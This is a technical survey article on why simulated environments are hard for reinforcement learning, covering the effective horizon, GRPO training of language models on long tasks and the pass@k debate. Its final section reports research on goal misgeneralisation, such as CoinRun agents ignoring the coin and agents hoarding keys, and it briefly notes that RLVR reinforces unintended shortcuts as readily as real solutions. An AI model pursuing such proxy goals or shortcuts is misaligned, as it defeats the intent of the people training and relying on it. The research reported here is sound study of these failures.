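In 2020, DeepMind's agent Agent57 outscored non-expert human players on all 57 games in a standard Atari set. Much of the recent work is about what makes a simulated world hard to learn, and exploration is only part of the difficulty.

Conserva, Sasso and Rauber (2025), in *On the Limits of Tabular Hardness Metrics for Deep RL*, built a library called Pharos that can present the same environment to an agent as a short list of numbers or as an image. Changing only the form of the observation could change the difficulty enormously. Measures from tabular theory, such as the diameter and the gaps in value between good and bad actions, were somewhat informative but predicted the performance of deep agents poorly.

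Long horizons also cause trouble when the agent does not explore. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) studies offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed set of recorded data. Many offline algorithms train their estimate of future reward in each state partly on their estimate for the next state, so errors pass backwards and add up. If each step added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, an estimate 100 steps before the reward would be wrong by 1. In the paper's experiments, this accumulated error was closely associated with poor performance, and larger networks did little to reduce it.

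*Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) shows that algorithms can rank differently on small and large amounts of data, and reports that standard evaluation practice led a line of research to incorrect conclusions.

Newer benchmarks make exploration the task and often test language-model agents. *UltraHorizon* (2026) places them in three environments where they must make discoveries over a very long run while seeing only part of the state, and ARC-AGI-3 gives them games they have never seen.

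### What random play reveals

PPO and DQN explore mostly at random, which in the worst case takes exponentially many episodes, yet they solve many games. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a property of the games that would explain this success.

An action's *random-play value* is the average total reward an agent collects if it takes the action now and then acts at random until the episode ends. In many environments, the action with the highest random-play value is also the best action for an agent that plays perfectly.

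In the Atari game Freeway, a chicken crosses a busy road. In one state early in the game, the value of moving up is 0.136 if the agent plays randomly afterwards, compared with 0.118 for standing still and 0.116 for moving down. Under perfect play, the values are 5, 4 and 4. The random-play values are far too low, but moving up still has the highest, and an agent needs only the ranking to choose the best action.

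### GORP and the formula

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this observation into an algorithm called GORP, short for Greedy Over Random Policy. It builds a plan one action at a time, in an environment without randomness:

1. From the point its plan has reached, GORP lists every possible sequence of the next k actions.
2. For each sequence it plays m episodes. In each one it follows the plan so far, then the sequence, and then random actions to the end.
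3. It finds the sequence with the highest average total reward and adds that sequence's first action to the plan.
4. It repeats this for the next step until the plan covers the whole episode.

With A actions, there are Aᵏ sequences of length k at each step. If episodes last H steps, GORP plays H × Aᵏ × m episodes, which is H²Aᵏm steps in total. Since m = A^(log_A(m)), this total equals H² × A^(k + log_A(m)).

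The *effective horizon* is that exponent, with k and m chosen as well as possible:

Hₑ = min over k of (k + log_A(mₖ))

Here mₖ is the smallest number of episodes per sequence with which GORP finds an optimal plan at least half the time. The first term, k, is the number of steps the agent has to search exhaustively. The second is the number of episodes needed to average out the noise in random play, expressed as extra steps of search. GORP needs H² × A^Hₑ steps, so for a given Hₑ the number of steps grows only with the square of the full horizon, H.

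### A horizon of 100 with an effective horizon of 3

Suppose the corridor from the first section has 100 doors with ten buttons each, so the full horizon is 100. The agent earns one point at door 1 and at every third door after it, ending with door 100.

With k = 3, GORP tries all 1,000 sequences of three presses at each door. A door that gives a point is never more than three presses away, so at least one sequence that starts with the correct button always earns another point, and no sequence that starts with a wrong button can. One episode per sequence is therefore enough, which gives 3 + log₁₀(1) = 3.

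Shorter searches give larger values. With k = 1, the correct button at door 2 leads to a point only if the next two random presses are also correct, which happens once in 100 tries. GORP then needs about 375 episodes per button for an even chance of getting every door right, and 1 + log₁₀(375) is about 3.6. With k = 2 it needs about 36 episodes per sequence, and 2 + log₁₀(36) is also about 3.6. The effective horizon is the smallest of these values, which is 3.

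GORP therefore solves the corridor in 100 × 1,000 = 100,000 episodes, or 10 million steps. Spacing the rewards further apart quickly makes the problem infeasible:

| Which doors pay | Effective horizon | Steps GORP needs | Time at a million steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every door | 1 | 100,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| Every third door | 3 | 10 million | 10 seconds |
| Every tenth door | 10 | 10¹⁴ | about 3 years |
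| Only the last door | about 100 | about 10¹⁰⁴ | about 10⁹⁰ years |

The horizon is 100 in every row. The record-keeping agent, which recognises the side room, would need at most 901 episodes in any row. GORP uses only total reward.

Delaying all the corridor's rewards until the end of the episode would leave the effective horizon at 3, because GORP would still get the same totals.

A better starting policy shortens the effective horizon. Suppose GORP finishes its episodes with a pretrained policy that picks the correct button half the time rather than a tenth of the time. A search with k = 1 then needs 14 episodes per button, the effective horizon falls to about 2.1, and GORP needs 14,000 episodes instead of 100,000.

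### BRIDGE and the test of the measure

To test whether the measure is informative about real algorithms, Laidlaw and colleagues built BRIDGE, a dataset of 155 deterministic environments from popular benchmarks. It has 67 Atari games, 55 levels from Procgen (a set of video games with computer-generated levels) and 33 small grid worlds from MiniGrid. They used a program to record every reward and transition in every reachable state, which let them calculate the best policy and the theoretical bounds for each environment. The environments have 3 to 18 actions and from tens to tens of millions of states. Horizons range from 10 to 200 steps, and some are shortened to keep the tables of states and transitions manageable.

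In 104 of the 155 environments, an agent can play optimally by always choosing the action that would give the highest expected return if it acted randomly from then on. PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of those 104 environments, but in only 15 of the other 51.

Laidlaw and colleagues then compared the number of steps that PPO and DQN needed with the predictions of several formulas. The covering length is the number of episodes random play would probably need to try every action in every state. The planning window is the number of steps ahead whose rewards the agent has to consider. The optimistic bound, S×A×H, applies to agents that explore strategically. In the table, a rank correlation of 1 would mean that the formula ranks the environments by difficulty perfectly, and the typical error is the median factor by which the formula is off.

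| Formula | Rank correlation, PPO / DQN | Typical error, PPO / DQN | Correct on whether the algorithm succeeds, PPO / DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 / 0.15 | 72 billion / 55 billion | 63% / 76% |
| Covering length | 0.35 / 0.27 | 6.3 million / 3.9 million | 72% / 85% |
| Planning window | 0.69 / 0.58 | 110,000 / 80,000 | 75% / 85% |
| Optimistic bound | 0.26 / 0.31 | 20 / 31 | 67% / 77% |
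| Effective horizon | 0.81 / 0.74 | 31 / 67 | 86% / 86% |

The effective horizon is the only measure that both ranks the environments well and comes within a factor of about a hundred of the actual numbers. It ranks difficulty for PPO slightly better than DQN's results do, which have a correlation of 0.77 with PPO's. The scores in the last column are less impressive than they look, because PPO succeeded in 61% of the environments and DQN in 75%, so always predicting success would score 61% for PPO and 75% for DQN. For DQN, the effective horizon also beats the planning window by only one point.

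In the first 50 steps of Freeway, where the agent has three actions, the effective horizon is at most 10.2, so GORP should need at most about 180 million training steps. The worst-case formula gives about 10²⁵. PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 1.5 million.

### Shaped rewards and pretrained policies

Designers often speed up learning with *reward shaping*, which adds small rewards for progress without changing the best policy. In a corridor with a reward only at the last door, for example, shaping can add rewards along the way. Laidlaw and colleagues made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid environments and tested whether the effective horizon predicted how much shaping sped up or slowed down learning. The correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The planning window predicted the change less well for PPO (0.20) but better for DQN (0.70).

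Another experiment started PPO in 82 environments from policies pretrained on human play or on similar environments. The changes predicted by the effective horizon had a correlation of 0.57 with the actual changes.

These predictions are less accurate than Laidlaw and colleagues claim. In the median environment, formulas that ignore rewards and starting policies, and so predict no change, were closer to the truth. For shaping, those formulas were off by a factor of 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN, while the effective horizon was off by 2.4 and 12. The effective horizon gives some indication of which environments benefit most, but it predicts the size of the benefit poorly.

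*Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why random-play values might matter to algorithms that never calculate them. A policy trained to copy the successful episodes of random play learns to prefer actions that turn out well when random actions follow, even though its own later actions will not be random. The paper calls such a policy incoherent and suggests that deep reinforcement learning algorithms approximate one. In small deterministic environments, a long effective horizon often coincided with high incoherence.

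### SQIRL and environments with randomness

GORP memorises a fixed list of actions, which doesn't work when the environment responds randomly. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to such environments with an algorithm called SQIRL (shallow Q-iteration via reinforcement learning).

To learn what to do at a given step, SQIRL plays m episodes, following the rules it has already learned for earlier steps and acting at random afterwards. It then trains a neural network to predict the later reward from the state and action, so that experience in one state informs its estimates for similar ones. GORP instead averages the results for one exact state, but a random environment may never produce that state again. To look further ahead, SQIRL retrains the network k−1 times, each time setting the target for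 an action to its immediate reward plus the best estimated value in the next state. It then fixes its rule for that step and moves on to the next.

In the revised formula, the effective horizon is the minimum over k of k + log_A(1/Δₖ²). Δₖ is the smallest gap, in any state, between the values of the best and next-best actions after a lookahead of k steps, with total reward scaled between 0 and 1. For ten actions and k = 1, a gap of 0.1 gives an effective horizon of 3 and a gap of 0.001 gives 7. The proof covers any regression method that predicts well on data like its training data, as neural networks usually do. Strategic algorithms have guarantees only for much more restricted kinds of function.

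Laidlaw and colleagues tested SQIRL on versions of the BRIDGE environments with "sticky" actions, where the environment repeats the previous action 25% of the time. Within five million steps, PPO solved 96 of the 155 environments, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and GORP 26. SQIRL solved 85% of the environments that both PPO and DQN solved, and none of those that both failed to solve. The correlation between the numbers of steps two algorithms needed, in environments both solved, was 0.83 for SQIRL and PPO but only 0.48 for PPO and DQN. On six full-length Atari games, SQIRL scored higher than both PPO and DQN in three and lower than both in two.

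This is good evidence that shallow lookahead on top of random play accounts for much of what these algorithms achieve. The comparison is uneven, because the experimenters searched for the best k and m in each environment but tuned PPO and DQN only slightly. PPO also solved 27 more environments than SQIRL did, so some of its success needs another explanation. One possibility is generalisation during exploration, where an agent that learns to avoid one obstacle then avoids similar ones and gets further. The effective horizon does not account for this, as Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledged in 2023. It also depends only on the underlying environment, so it would be the same for the list-of-numbers and image versions that Conserva and colleagues found so different.

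### The Effective Horizon Challenge

If benchmarks are solvable because their effective horizons are short, the same algorithms should struggle when the effective horizon is long, even if everything else is easy. Laidlaw, Khalil and colleagues tested this in *The Effective Horizon Challenge* (2025) with 43 new environments. These had small state spaces, short episodes, deterministic transitions and shaped rewards, but much longer effective horizons than earlier benchmarks. PPO found an optimal policy in 8 of the 43 and DQN in 12. In the 155 original BRIDGE environments, PPO had found one in 95 and DQN in 117.

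The failures are hard to explain by the environment's size. With 1,000 states, five actions and 50 steps per episode, the optimistic bound is only 250,000 steps, so strategic exploration would need little experience. The shaped rewards evidently did not lead PPO and DQN to the best policy. In a corridor where the wrong buttons give small rewards, an agent that judged buttons by random play would rank them wrongly, and it would need a deeper search to correct the ranking.

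These results change how much can be concluded from success on the older benchmarks. PPO solved 95 of the BRIDGE environments, and in 80 of those the best action already ranks first when actions are judged by the results of random play. Conserva and colleagues observe that researchers often choose benchmarks by intuition and popularity, and games on which standard algorithms make visible progress are probably more likely to become popular. A high score on such a benchmark shows that an algorithm can learn from rewards that random play finds, but it is weak evidence about tasks where random play finds no reward or makes a worse action look best.

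Many practical tasks may well have short effective horizons, especially for an agent that starts from a good pretrained policy. For most of these tasks, nobody can check this directly, because the calculation needs a complete table of the environment. A designer can instead run GORP's first step and see whether any short sequence of actions followed by random play earns more than the others. If every sequence earns zero, the designer learns only that the effective horizon is longer than the test had the compute to search.

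## Experiments with language models trained on long tasks

A designer who trains a language model to prove theorems or write software has no complete table of the environment, so they can't compute the effective horizon. They can still measure how often the model succeeds and how training changes that rate. Most of these experiments use *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each final answer and typically gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.

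### How a language model explores

The training algorithm has the model write several attempts at each problem, which differ because the model samples each token at random from its probabilities. The algorithm then makes the attempts that scored well more likely and the others less likely, and repeats this with the updated model. This is on-policy training with random exploration and, in its basic form, no novelty bonus. An attempt that scored well through an unintended shortcut gets the same reinforcement as one with the same score that solved the problem as intended.

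*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced one of the most widely used algorithms, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). GRPO judges each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

Advantage = (score of the attempt − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO uses an attempt's advantage to raise or lower the probability of every token in it.

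If all eight attempts are wrong, each score equals the average and every advantage is zero. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a zero-advantage group and points out that it is most likely on problems beyond the model's current ability, from which the model could learn the most. *RePO* (2025) notes that the advantages are also zero when a problem is so easy that every attempt is right. A model trained with GRPO can therefore learn only from problems where some attempts succeed and others fail.

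Dividing by the standard deviation strengthens the signal from rare successes. A single success in a group of G attempts has an advantage of √(G−1), which is 2.6 for a group of 8 and 7.9 for a group of 64, the size that *DeepSeekMath* used. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, describes a proposal to drop the division because it favours problems where results vary little. But without the division, problems with only a few successes count for less, and those may be especially valuable.

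### The arithmetic of a long task

Suppose a task takes 100 decisions, the model gets each one right with probability 0.9, and a single mistake ruins the attempt. The chance of success is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 37,600. A group of 16 attempts contains a success about 0.04% of the time, so GRPO would need about 2,350 groups on average to get any signal.

| Chance that each decision is right | Decisions in the task | Attempts that succeed | Groups of 16 with both successes and failures |
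|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 100 | 1 in 37,600 | 0.04% |
| 0.95 | 100 | 1 in 169 | 9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 1 in 23,200 | 0.07% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 37% | 99.9% |

If the model gets each decision right with probability 0.99, almost every group gives a signal on the 100-decision task, but almost none does on a 1,000-decision task. To keep the success rate at 37% as tasks get longer, the model's error rate per decision has to fall in inverse proportion to the length of the task.

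With ten options at each decision, the task matches the largest combination lock, and random guessing succeeds once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts. If pretraining gives the model a 0.9 chance of choosing correctly at each decision, the model succeeds once in 37,600 attempts, and at 0.99 it succeeds more than one time in three. Pretraining therefore solves most of the exploration problem. Reinforcement learning then increases the frequency of successes that the model already produces occasionally, which is why the base model's coverage matters so much in Foster and colleagues' theory.

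The calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and can't be corrected. A model that corrects half its mistakes is in effect right 95% of the time, so it succeeds more than 200 times as often. In real tasks, some decisions are also harder than others, and one that the model almost always gets wrong can matter more than the other 99.

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, measured the effect of task length in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with GRPO. Nearly all its attempts had an advantage close to zero at the start, and about 55% still did after 150 rounds. The trained model completed 76.7% of tasks that need at most four actions, but 53.5% of those that need more than seven.

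Credit assignment was a problem as well as exploration. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage, so it penalises a correct early action when a later mistake makes the attempt fail. Wang and colleagues looked at cases where the model took the same action in the same state in several attempts. At the peak, more than 40% of these actions had a positive advantage in one attempt and a negative one in another.

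### Signal per unit of compute

Toby Ord, a philosopher, argued in 2025 that a model gets less signal from each unit of compute as tasks get longer. A pass-or-fail grade carries at most one bit of information, whether the attempt took 500 tokens or 500,000, and far less when the result is almost certain in advance. If a model gets each decision right 99% of the time, a grade carries about 0.95 bits on a task of 100 decisions and about 0.0007 bits on a task of 1,000. The longer attempt also uses about ten times as many tokens, so the information per token falls by a factor of about 14,000.

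Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, prove a related result about the training signal. If a task has n subproblems, the model solves each with probability p, and only the final outcome earns a reward, then the signal-to-noise ratio of each update is proportional to p^(n/2). For 100 subproblems and a p of 0.9, that factor is about 0.005. Averaging over more attempts improves the ratio only with the square root of their number, so the number of attempts needed grows as 1/pⁿ, which is again 37,600 in this example.

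Reliability per decision need not stay fixed as tasks get longer, because designers can train a model on short tasks first and move to longer ones as it improves, if the skills transfer. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found such transfer on Countdown puzzles, where the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Training improved performance on puzzles with more numbers than the model had trained on, and on puzzles whose solutions had unfamiliar structures.

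Another answer is to grade parts of the attempt separately. Fu and colleagues prove that if each part earns its own reward, the signal-to-noise ratio falls no faster than 1/log n under certain conditions, and rises with n when the subproblems are independent. Also, the number of bits in a grade measures how uncertain the grade was, not how much the model can gain from it. One grade that identifies a rare success reinforces thousands of tokens that the model could already write.

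### The case that training adds no new abilities

If reinforcement learning amplifies what the model already does occasionally, it may never teach anything the base model could not do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this using *pass@k*, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with a large k indicates what the model can do at all. A model that solves a problem with probability p per attempt has a 1 − (1−p)ᵏ chance of solving it within k attempts, so a problem it solves 1% of the time has a pass@256 of 92%.

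Yue and colleagues compared base or instruction-tuned models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained versions solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the original models caught up and overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version. During one training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

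Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems in 5% of attempts, and after training it solves one every time and the other never. Pass@1 rises from 5% to 50%, but pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' results. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to very hard problems in one benchmark. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 problems it solved, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On a competition set, the base model could also solve nearly all the problems that the trained model could solve.

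They also compared six training algorithms. Each trained model's pass@1 was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so none came close to reliably solving the problems that the base model solved only occasionally. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 helped slightly. Distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every k.

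Whether training appears to add a new ability depends partly on the length of the tasks, because pass@256 is not a fixed limit on ability. A model that is right 90% of the time on each of 100 decisions has a pass@256 of only 0.7%. If training raises its reliability on each decision to 99%, it succeeds on 37% of single attempts. By the pass@k test it has gained a new ability, although it already made each decision correctly 90% of the time. The mathematics problems in these experiments were short enough for base models to solve many of them within a few hundred attempts, which left less room for this kind of gain.

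### Evidence that training can extend the base model

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, May 2025) argued the opposite, that prolonged reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, explains this view by saying that models can discover new solutions and reinforce them when given unfamiliar tasks and enough training time. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two findings by splitting training into stages. Early training mostly exploits what already works and may narrow the range of problems the model can solve, while prolonged training encourages exploration and can widen it.

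Training for longer is not enough by itself. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model for 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its average success rate on a single attempt (pass@1) on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the average share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, 64% of the training effort went to problems the model already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, up from 16% at the start.

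Chen and colleagues argue that a fall in pass@256 can hide new abilities. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is probably already close to 100%, so further training on it cannot raise the measure and can only make the model's answers less varied. The argument is weaker when the one success was lucky. A model that solves a problem on average once in a thousand attempts has a 0.8% chance of at least one success in eight, and its pass@256 is only 23%, so training on that problem could still raise the measure.

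Some problems that the base model had failed 256 times became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Updating the model only on problems with no success in eight attempts raised its pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

Such updates would be impossible under GRPO's formula, which gives no signal when every answer in a group fails. But Chen and colleagues score a wrong answer as −1, so if the algorithm does not subtract the group's average, failures still lower the probability of the answers the model has just tried. This raises the probability of other answers, which can include a correct one. The agent in the disguised corridor could also use failures, but only to rule out sequences, whereas a language model may generalise from them.

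*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also found that it helps to keep a model from losing the ability to solve problems it could solve before training. Its method uses the base model's attempts to identify problems that the model solves only occasionally, and is designed to preserve the variety of the model's answers to them. Most of the method's advantage came from the model remaining able to solve these problems. The experiments covered one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

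In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues gave a model 256 attempts at every problem, selected 10 problems that it rarely solved and 10 that were slightly too hard for it, and trained it on a teacher's worked solutions to those 20. GRPO then made the new methods reliable. Across five models and three mathematics benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5 points. This shows that small amounts of outside help can extend the range of problems a model can solve. Because that help is a form of distillation, the result is consistent with Yue and colleagues' conclusion about training on outcomes alone.

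Results on new combinations of familiar skills are harder to fit with that conclusion. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on programming tasks that simulate moving objects. The model's success rate stayed near zero for a long time, then jumped to about 70% around the 200th training step. The base model had solved a few of the basic tasks before training, so the plateau did not start from zero. The trained model could also combine skills it had learned separately, but its success rate stayed near zero on tasks with qualitatively new dynamics, such as perfectly periodic trajectories.

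The survey also cites a proof that a whole family of training algorithms can make no progress if the base model never generates a correct answer. Language models normally give every token some probability, however small, so in practice "never" means "not within the number of attempts the designer can run", and the dispute depends on that number. On present evidence, outcome rewards can make rare successes common and combine existing skills. Evidence that they produce methods unlike anything in the base model is much weaker, and nearly all of it comes from small open models.

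### Credit from hindsight

Methods from 2026 try to get more signal out of long attempts. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses credit assignment. GRPO compares every action with the average result from the start of the task, but the chance of success changes along the way. For example, an agent is much more likely to find the answer after a successful web search, so that average is a poor standard for judging later steps.

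Hindsight Policy Optimization (HPO) estimates which individual actions helped. A small pretrained model converts each action and its context into a point in space, so that search queries with the same meaning but different wording end up close together. HPO compares the points from all current attempts with those from successful ones, and gives a higher advantage to actions that resemble those in successful attempts. It combines this advantage with GRPO's advantage for the whole attempt.

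On seven question-answering benchmarks that require searching, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with HPO averaged 43.9%, compared with 39.5% for GRPO. On TextCraft, a text game about crafting objects, it succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 87% for GRPO. HPO's extra calculation added about 0.8% to training time.

These figures come from a version that takes its successful examples from a fixed store, which lets it learn even when every current attempt fails. Its prior knowledge consists of these stored successes and the pretrained model's judgement of similarity. But the successes came from repeatedly sampling the initial model, so the store would be empty for a task that the initial model never solved. Similarity can also mislead, and Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the method accepts some bias in return for less noise.

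### Milestones

Wang and colleagues' method, BEACON, splits each attempt into segments at milestones, such as picking up the right object or finishing heating it. Every action in a segment that ends in a milestone earns a reward, which shrinks by 5% for each step further from the milestone. BEACON then compares each segment only with segments from other attempts that reached the same milestone, so a later failure does not count against the segment. BEACON adds the result to GRPO's comparison of whole attempts.

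On the long ALFWorld tasks, BEACON succeeded 92.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for GRPO. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the rates were 75.6% and 56.8%. BEACON mainly addresses credit assignment, but it also makes exploration easier because the model can still learn from an attempt that reaches a milestone and then fails. Under GRPO, 39–47% of attempts were partial successes like this, and they received the same zero reward as complete failures.

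Wang and colleagues tested how much the gain depended on knowing the right milestones. Average success across all ALFWorld tasks was 91.4% with the real milestones and 74.2% with randomly placed ones, barely above GRPO's 72.8%. The method's prior knowledge is therefore in the milestone detector, which someone has to design for each environment.

Rewarding only milestones can also teach the agent the wrong behavior. When Wang and colleagues removed the comparison of final outcomes, success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%, because the agent learned actions that reached milestones but led to failure. All the results come from a single random seed, and "long" here means the best solution takes more than seven actions.

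### Matching points in a reference solution

Fu and colleagues' progressive point matching extends partial credit to problems without visible milestones. It breaks one reference solution per problem into intermediate results, or points, such as the lemmas in a proof. Each segment of the model's attempt earns a reward for every new point it reaches. An attempt that reaches the final answer by another route gets credit for all the points. If the goal is reliably achievable, the best policies under these rewards are therefore the same as under a reward for the final answer alone.

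The table shows success rates on GSM-Infinite, a set of computer-generated arithmetic problems, after equal amounts of training. The problems get longer from left to right.

| Method | 8 steps | 16 steps | 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 13.4% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| GRPO, final answer only | 68.4% | 8.4% | 9.1% |
| Point matching, one reward per attempt | 75.8% | 33.4% | 8.9% |
| Point matching, a reward per segment | 65.2% | 41.5% | 19.1% |

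On the shortest problems, rewarding each segment did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO. On 24-step problems, it was the only version of the method that helped much, even though the version that rewarded whole attempts used the same points. At that length, it mattered which part of the attempt made progress, as well as whether there was any.

Fu and colleagues also trained on mathematics problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts. GRPO could make no progress on these problems, and point matching did better than the best alternative, which puts part of the reference solution in the prompt. On a broader set of mathematics problems, point matching scored higher than GRPO on one competition (37.9% against 35.4%) and lower on another (53.5% against 56.0%).

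The method addresses both difficulties. Rewarding each segment helps with credit assignment, and intermediate rewards bring the first reward closer to the start, as rewarding every third door did in the corridor. The method relies on a lot of prior knowledge because it needs a complete solution to every training problem and, outside simple tasks, a second language model to judge which points an attempt has reached.

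### Hints from the environment

*Environments as Scaffold* (Yuan, Jin and Cao, 2026) targets exploration directly by making the environment more informative during training. In a simulated science laboratory, for example, the agent may get a hint to enter the laboratory when it would otherwise search a classroom for materials. In the first half of training, the agent receives suggested actions early in each episode. In the second half, it receives extra information about the state, such as its progress on the task, later in the episode. The environment provides this help only half the time, and the tests use the ordinary environment without hints.

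Across two models, three training algorithms and two benchmarks, the hints raised average scores by 2.82 percentage points. Gains in the science simulation ranged from 1.6 to 7 points. The hints sometimes lowered scores on tasks where the agent should have questioned the request. When the user had left out essential information, one model's score fell from 41% to 34%. Yuan and colleagues suspect that training with guidance makes agents too ready to act.

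The designers supply the prior knowledge here, because they have to know which actions are useful and when to suggest them. On AppWorld, a harder benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, both models failed every training attempt even with hints, so they never received a positive reward.

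## Experiments on behaviour in states that training rarely reached

Once on-policy training succeeds, the agent spends most of its time in states that lead to reward and learns little more about other states. An agent that has learned the code to the twenty-door corridor no longer enters the side room. If somebody later puts it there, its behaviour depends on updates from other states.

If an agent stores what it learns in a table, the entry for an unvisited state keeps its starting value. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so each update also changes the policy in states the agent has never seen, and those changes go untested during training. The network often generalises sensibly, but researchers have built experiments to find out when it doesn't and whether designers can tell before the agent is in use.

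### The arithmetic of rare states

Suppose a state comes up once in a million episodes. The chance that 100,000 training episodes all miss it is (1 − 10⁻⁶)^100,000, or about 90%. If people then use the agent 100 million times, it reaches the state about 100 times.

| Training episodes | Chance that training never reaches the state |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90% |
| 1 million | 37% |
| 3 million | 5% |
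| 10 million | 0.005% |

Individually rare states can also add up to many encounters in deployment. If 1,000 situations each occur on average once in a million episodes, 100,000 training episodes will reach about 95 of them and miss about 905. The missed situations together occur in about 0.09% of episodes, or about 90,000 times in 100 million episodes of deployment.

A designer can estimate that share without knowing what the missing situations are. The Good–Turing estimate divides the number of situations that occurred exactly once in training by the number of episodes, which here gives about 90 divided by 100,000, or 0.09%. The designer needs a way to tell situations apart, and the estimate holds only if the agent's later use resembles its training. Otherwise, a state that never occurred in training can be common in use.

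### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game with computer-generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

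Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, in which the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an unintended goal. "Move right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward in every training level, so reward alone could not determine which goal the agent learned. "Move right" was apparently easier to learn.

An agent that ignores the coin sometimes runs into it anyway, so success rates should be compared with a baseline. The follow-up paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The paper suggests that the small difference may come only from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

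Training on many levels did not prevent the failure, because the coin was in the same place in all of them. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it much more reliably. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that placing coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. In a maze, by contrast, a mouse trained with cheese in or near the top right corner kept relying on that location until the region where cheese could appear was quite large.

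Even the "move right" description is only approximate. PPO trains an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, with no discernible difference when a coin was present. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, the actor went through it in all 114 cases, past the point the critic rated highest, so the two components had learned different substitutes for the intended goal.

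Another of their experiments shows how an agent can learn to pursue a step towards a delayed reward instead of the reward itself. The agent collects keys and spends them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In tests there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys were an easier goal to learn because the agent comes across them more often than it earns a reward.

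### Missing experience and wrong rewards

Undesirable behaviour in a new situation can have several causes, which call for different remedies. Langosco and colleagues point out that unintended behaviour still scores well on the reward function if the reward was misspecified, but scores badly if the agent's goal has misgeneralised. A designer can therefore distinguish these two causes by scoring the agent's behaviour in the new situation with the training reward function.

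| Cause | Competent in the new situation? | Score on the training reward there | What helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills did not generalise | No | Low | More varied practice |
| Goal misgeneralised | Yes | Low | Training where the two goals lead to different behaviour |
| Reward misspecified | Yes | High | A different reward |

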